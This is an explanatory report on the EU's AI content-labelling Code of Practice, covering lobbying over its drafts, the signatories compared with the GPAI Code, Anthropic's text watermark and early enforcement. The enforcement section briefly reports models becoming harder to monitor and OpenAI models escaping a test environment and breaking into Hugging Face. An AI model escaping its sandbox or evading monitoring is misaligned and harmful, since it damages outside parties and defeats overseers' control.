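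On detection, BSA and Google both opposed the hosting rule, which was dropped, and both wanted it to be voluntary to detect AI content, which the chairs refused. BSA also proposed that keeping logs should be enough for systems used only inside a company, but the final text rules out relying on logs alone. BSA objected to "mandating" forensic detection as well, though the second draft had already made it optional.

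Small companies had worried about the cost, and the final text lets a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users a reasonable fee for detection if its detector is expensive to run. Small companies may also use marking tools from any supplier that meets the requirements. The second draft had accepted only suppliers that had adhered to the Code, a condition that Google also opposed.

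Civil society groups and academics got some of the stronger safeguards they wanted:

- Researchers, fact-checkers, media and civil society organisations get free access to detectors with no limit on the number of requests, even from companies that may charge others.
- Signatories may not sell or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the markings, a ban that was not in the second draft.

The final text dropped the mandatory public watermark, which would have made it easier to trace content stripped of its metadata. It also dropped the requirement that labels stay with deepfakes wherever feasible. News publishers gained slightly. A publisher that already follows editorial standards can use its existing procedures to claim the exemption for text reviewed by humans, while other deployers must have a human review policy and name who is responsible.

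### More time through the Digital Omnibus

The chairs could change the Code's measures but not the date on which Article 50 began to apply. Only the EU legislators, who were then working on the Digital Omnibus, could change that date. The European Commission proposed delaying the providers' marking duty until 2 February 2027. The final law gives providers until 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Systems launched since then have had to comply from the start, and deployers got no extra time to begin labelling.

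The grace period helped the largest developers more than most of the changes to the Code did, at least in the short term. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini were already on the market, so their providers had almost six months after the final text to start marking AI-generated content, instead of less than eight weeks. The delay did not reduce what they eventually had to do.

It is less clear who obtained the postponement. BSA asked for the Code to be consistent with the Digital Omnibus, but it did not request a postponement in its second submission, and Google did not request one in its paper. Companies may well have lobbied the Parliament and the member states for more time, but these two documents are not evidence of it.

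### The same arguments as in 2025, and the question of access

Much of this was familiar from the first code. In its 2025 paper *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google warned of "overly prescriptive" rules and complained of "scope creep", disproportionate disclosure and risks to trade secrets and security. The Lobbyregister lists the paper under *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), the entry in which Google's German subsidiary registered its lobbying on the GPAI Code. A year later, Google made the same complaints about watermarks and labels.

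Other model providers had made similar arguments. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential joint paper by unnamed providers from early 2025, objected to measures that went beyond the Act. It also asked for a clearer distinction between measures that count towards legal compliance and those that are only encouraged. Google made almost the same request over the labelling Code, and this time the chairs met it in full.

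The repeated arguments can still be right. The chairs of the labelling Code admitted that parts of their first draft had gone beyond the Act. But companies raised the same objection to measures with a reasonable legal basis, such as detection tools, so we have to judge it separately for each measure.

There is much less evidence of privileged access for the labelling Code than for the first code. The AI Office held workshops for providers only on the first code, and nothing comparable has come to light about the labelling Code. In its paper, Google repeatedly refers to a third draft on which it hoped to comment, although the chairs had already ruled out another round, which suggests that the company was no better informed about the timetable than others.

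It is unclear whether the big developers had special access this time. Bontcheva's remark about the token threshold shows that major providers were consulted on at least one specific number, but not whether other participants could join that discussion. The chairs also accepted comments outside the official survey. Bontcheva and colleagues mention "additional feedback from other stakeholders" on the first draft without naming them. The AI Office has not published a list of the chairs' private meetings, and nobody appears to have investigated the second process as closely as campaigners did the first, so any special access may have gone unnoticed.

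## Who signed each code, and what the frontier labs did (July 2025 to December 2026)

Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing the labelling Code, after repeatedly warning the chairs that companies might not sign. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed, and all five had signed the GPAI Code the year before. Meta refused to sign the GPAI Code but signed the labelling Code. xAI signed one chapter of the GPAI Code and does not appear among the labelling Code's signatories.

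### The two signing rounds

The AI Office invited companies to sign the GPAI Code on 17 July 2025, a week after publishing it. It planned to name the signatories on 1 August, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This first group had 26 companies, Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office asked providers with models already on the market to sign before 1 August but set no deadline. Companies that only plan to develop a model may also sign.

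Companies had almost seven weeks to get onto the first list of signatories to the labelling Code. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, gives the signing deadline as 22 July, but the European Commission extended it to 27 July. Google made its announcement between the two dates. Meta wrote on Tuesday 28 July that it had confirmed its decision "earlier this week", so probably on Monday, the final day. Both companies therefore needed the extension, unless they had signed before saying so in public.

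About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, about half of them small, recently founded companies. By 18 November the European Commission counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The labelling Code therefore has about twelve times as many signatories as the GPAI Code, but these totals are a poor measure of which code is more popular with AI developers. Only current or future providers of general-purpose models can sign the GPAI Code. The labelling Code is also open to organisations that only use generative AI, and makers of watermarking and detection tools can sign its provider section. Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors have signed it. Dentsu has too, and in August called itself the first global advertising holding company to do so. Some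 groups are also counted several times. Local offices of the agencies McCann and Universal Media account for 14 of the deployer signatures.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the GPAI Code, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Ten of the 21 have also signed the provider section of the labelling Code: Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Bria, Cohere, Dweve, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Another, the telecoms company Fastweb, signed only the deployer section. The other ten, including Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow, have signed neither section.

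The European Commission's list of GPAI Code signatories had grown to 28 companies plus xAI by April 2026. By 1 August, eight of them were no longer on it and a new signatory, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The eight were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing, none of them a large or well-known model developer. The Commission gave no reason. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and with the AI Office due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August, some may have decided that they had no general-purpose model for the Code to cover. The AI Office could also have removed them for that reason.

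### The developers compared

The table combines the September list for the GPAI Code with the November list for the labelling Code.

| Company | GPAI Code | Labelling Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Provider section |
| Google | Signed | Provider section |
| Microsoft | Signed | Provider section |
| Mistral | Signed | Provider section |
| OpenAI | Signed | Provider section |
| Aleph Alpha | Signed | Provider section |
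| Cohere | Signed | Provider section |
| Black Forest Labs | Signed | Both sections |
| Meta | Refused | Provider section |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Not listed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not listed |
| IBM | Signed | Not listed |
| Alibaba | Not listed | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed |

Of the missing companies, only Meta has publicly refused to sign. The others may have decided against signing, may still be deciding, or may have signed but not yet been listed. For the GPAI Code, the AI Office publishes the names of only those signatories that agree to be named. The European Commission also stresses that not signing the labelling Code does not in itself break the law.

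xAI could sign a single chapter because the GPAI Code allows companies to opt out of the others. It has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The chapter it accepted was the longest and the most demanding. The labelling Code offers less choice. An organisation can sign one section without the other, but it has to accept every commitment in that section.

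None of the largest developers signed the deployer section, although the Commission invites organisations that are both providers and deployers to sign both sections. This may be because they think they seldom publish deepfakes or AI-written news themselves. Their signatures therefore cover the machine-readable marks in their products' output, while visible labels are left to their customers.

### Why Meta signed the second code

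Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the GPAI Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also sided with European companies that had warned of regulatory over-reach.

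A year later, Meta struck a different tone when Markus Reinisch, who runs its public policy in Europe, presented the signature as a continuation of what the company was already doing in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. He pointed out that Meta had announced its approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024 and had recently released a research demo that checks whether an image came from Meta AI. He also mentioned Meta's work in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose open standard many companies use for signed metadata. He did not mention the GPAI Code, so we have to infer why Meta treated the two codes differently.

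The simplest explanation is that the second code requires less. PPC Land argues that there is no contradiction, since one code covers the models and the other covers marking what they produce. The chairs of the labelling Code had also made it voluntary to follow measures that went beyond the Act, which left less basis for Kaplan's second objection. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Meta could have signed only the Transparency chapter of the GPAI Code, which mainly requires documentation, just as xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta rejected all three chapters, so in 2025 it probably objected to the whole project as much as to particular burdens.

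Meta's existing work on labels and metadata may also be a reason it signed. Article 50 would have required it to mark its output whether it signed or not, and a company that already has much of the technology gives up little by signing. Other signatories were in the same position. OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to images since 2024, and by June 2026 its images also carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Together these provide the two layers that the Code requires for images. This explanation is weaker for text, where some companies had to introduce new measures.

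Signing is said to help partly because companies may have to deal with many national authorities. PPC Land notes that each authority may assess a non-signatory's alternative measures for itself, whereas signatories can rely on the Code throughout the Union. This could matter a great deal to a company that builds its product on someone else's model. It matters much less to Meta, because the AI Office probably supervises most of Meta's AI products.

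Narrower duties and work that Meta had already done probably best explain the difference together. The fines don't explain it, since they can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, both for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models and for unmarked output. Meta also hadn't yet felt the consequences of refusing the first code, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026.

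### Reservations from those who signed both

Google signed both codes with reservations. In July 2025 Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, said that the final GPAI Code was closer to supporting Europe's economic goals but that the Code and the Act still risked slowing AI development there. In July 2026 Karen Massin, Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, warned against adding regulatory complexity while the technology was still changing in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026). She also feared that overlapping labels and legal notices would confuse people. Reinisch made almost the same point for Meta four days later.

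Google also stood to gain from the Code, because every provider that needs a watermark to comply is a potential user of its technology. Massin mentioned partnerships with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI to spread SynthID, and Anthropic has since adopted a version of Google's technique for text. Google's response to the drafts had concentrated on the costs, so its lobbying only partly reflects its interests.

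OpenAI responded sooner and more favourably. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) came out on 11 June, the day after the final text. In it, the company noted that it was the first US company to sign the GPAI Code and said it had helped draft the new one "alongside hundreds of other stakeholders". Its only reservation was that the authorities should apply the new Code flexibly, given the limits of current techniques.

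### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of how it is carrying out the labelling Code. In August 2026 it announced that new Claude models would watermark their text and attach C2PA metadata to the files they produce. At that time OpenAI mainly watermarked images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

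Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A language model writes word by word, normally using a random number to choose when several words are about equally suitable. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced, and work out how likely it is that Claude was involved. The check finds little evidence where only one word is right, as in a sum or most program code.

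The announcement drew criticism that watermarking must make writing worse, because it influences which words the model picks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the replies that the news site Euractiv collected. Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the Code has a threshold of 200 tokens. Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the criticism.

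The watermark replaces the source of the randomness and does not push Claude towards words it would otherwise have avoided. Anthropic found no effect on quality in its own tests. Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Both companies have a stake in the result, but DeepMind's test used ordinary conversations with real users.

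A second concern was that Claude would mark text that people had written themselves. Axios warned that if a press officer used Claude only to tidy up a draft, the document might test as AI-generated. Anthropic explained that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to register, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. The watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, so a positive result is weak evidence of who wrote the text.

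Anthropic also applies the watermark for users outside Europe. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that a company can switch it on without retraining the model, so Anthropic could have limited it to users in the EU. A reader replied that the Act can also apply when the output is later used in the EU. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region, though it is looking at other approaches.

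By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including those launched before August. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how they choose words. The watermark is also present when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic applies it at the model level, which the Code encourages but does not require.

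Detection is less open. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for files, but its text detector is in private preview for some business customers and for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Ordinary readers therefore still can't check whether Claude wrote an article. This restriction seems compatible with the Code, which allows providers to limit text detection to verified experts.

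### The taskforces

Signatories of the GPAI Code can join a Signatory Taskforce to discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. The AI Office set up the taskforce on 2 February 2026, when the Code had 29 signatories, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most of them joined.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, a year after the Code came out, the signatories were still discussing substantial questions about what they had agreed to. One was the use of "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to relax its own precautions if a competitor releases an unsafe model. According to Uuk, the AI Office said that companies could rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures. The Office also went through the duty to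 tell rightsholders which web crawlers a company uses and to notify them automatically of changes.

The Commission planned two taskforces for the labelling Code, to share good practice and give feedback on how the measures work. It meant to launch them in September 2026, within two months of the first signatures, whereas signatories of the GPAI Code had waited six months for theirs. On 18 November it still described them as "to be launched in September 2026", but this is only weak evidence of a delay, because it may have updated the list of signatories without updating that sentence.

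### Early enforcement

The AI Office has already questioned two companies that signed both codes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the Code.

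In an open letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA called on the Commission to enforce the rules fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also argued that the EU must be able to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rely largely on providers' own declarations. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The law also has gaps. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it was unclear whether the Act applied, since it generally exempts testing before release.

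Outsiders can check compliance with the labelling Code more easily, at least for images and other files, because anyone can read the metadata. But it is too early to judge how well the signatories are doing, since the grace period for systems already on the market ended only on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

National enforcement is only beginning too. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that Poland's AI authority started work on 28 October and was the first in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, order them to fix problems or stop using a system, and impose fines. Authorities like Poland's will supervise most of the publishers and advertisers that signed the deployer section. The EU's common technical standards for marking and detection are still in preparation, according to ifeng,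 so in some cases companies don't yet know which standard they will have to meet.
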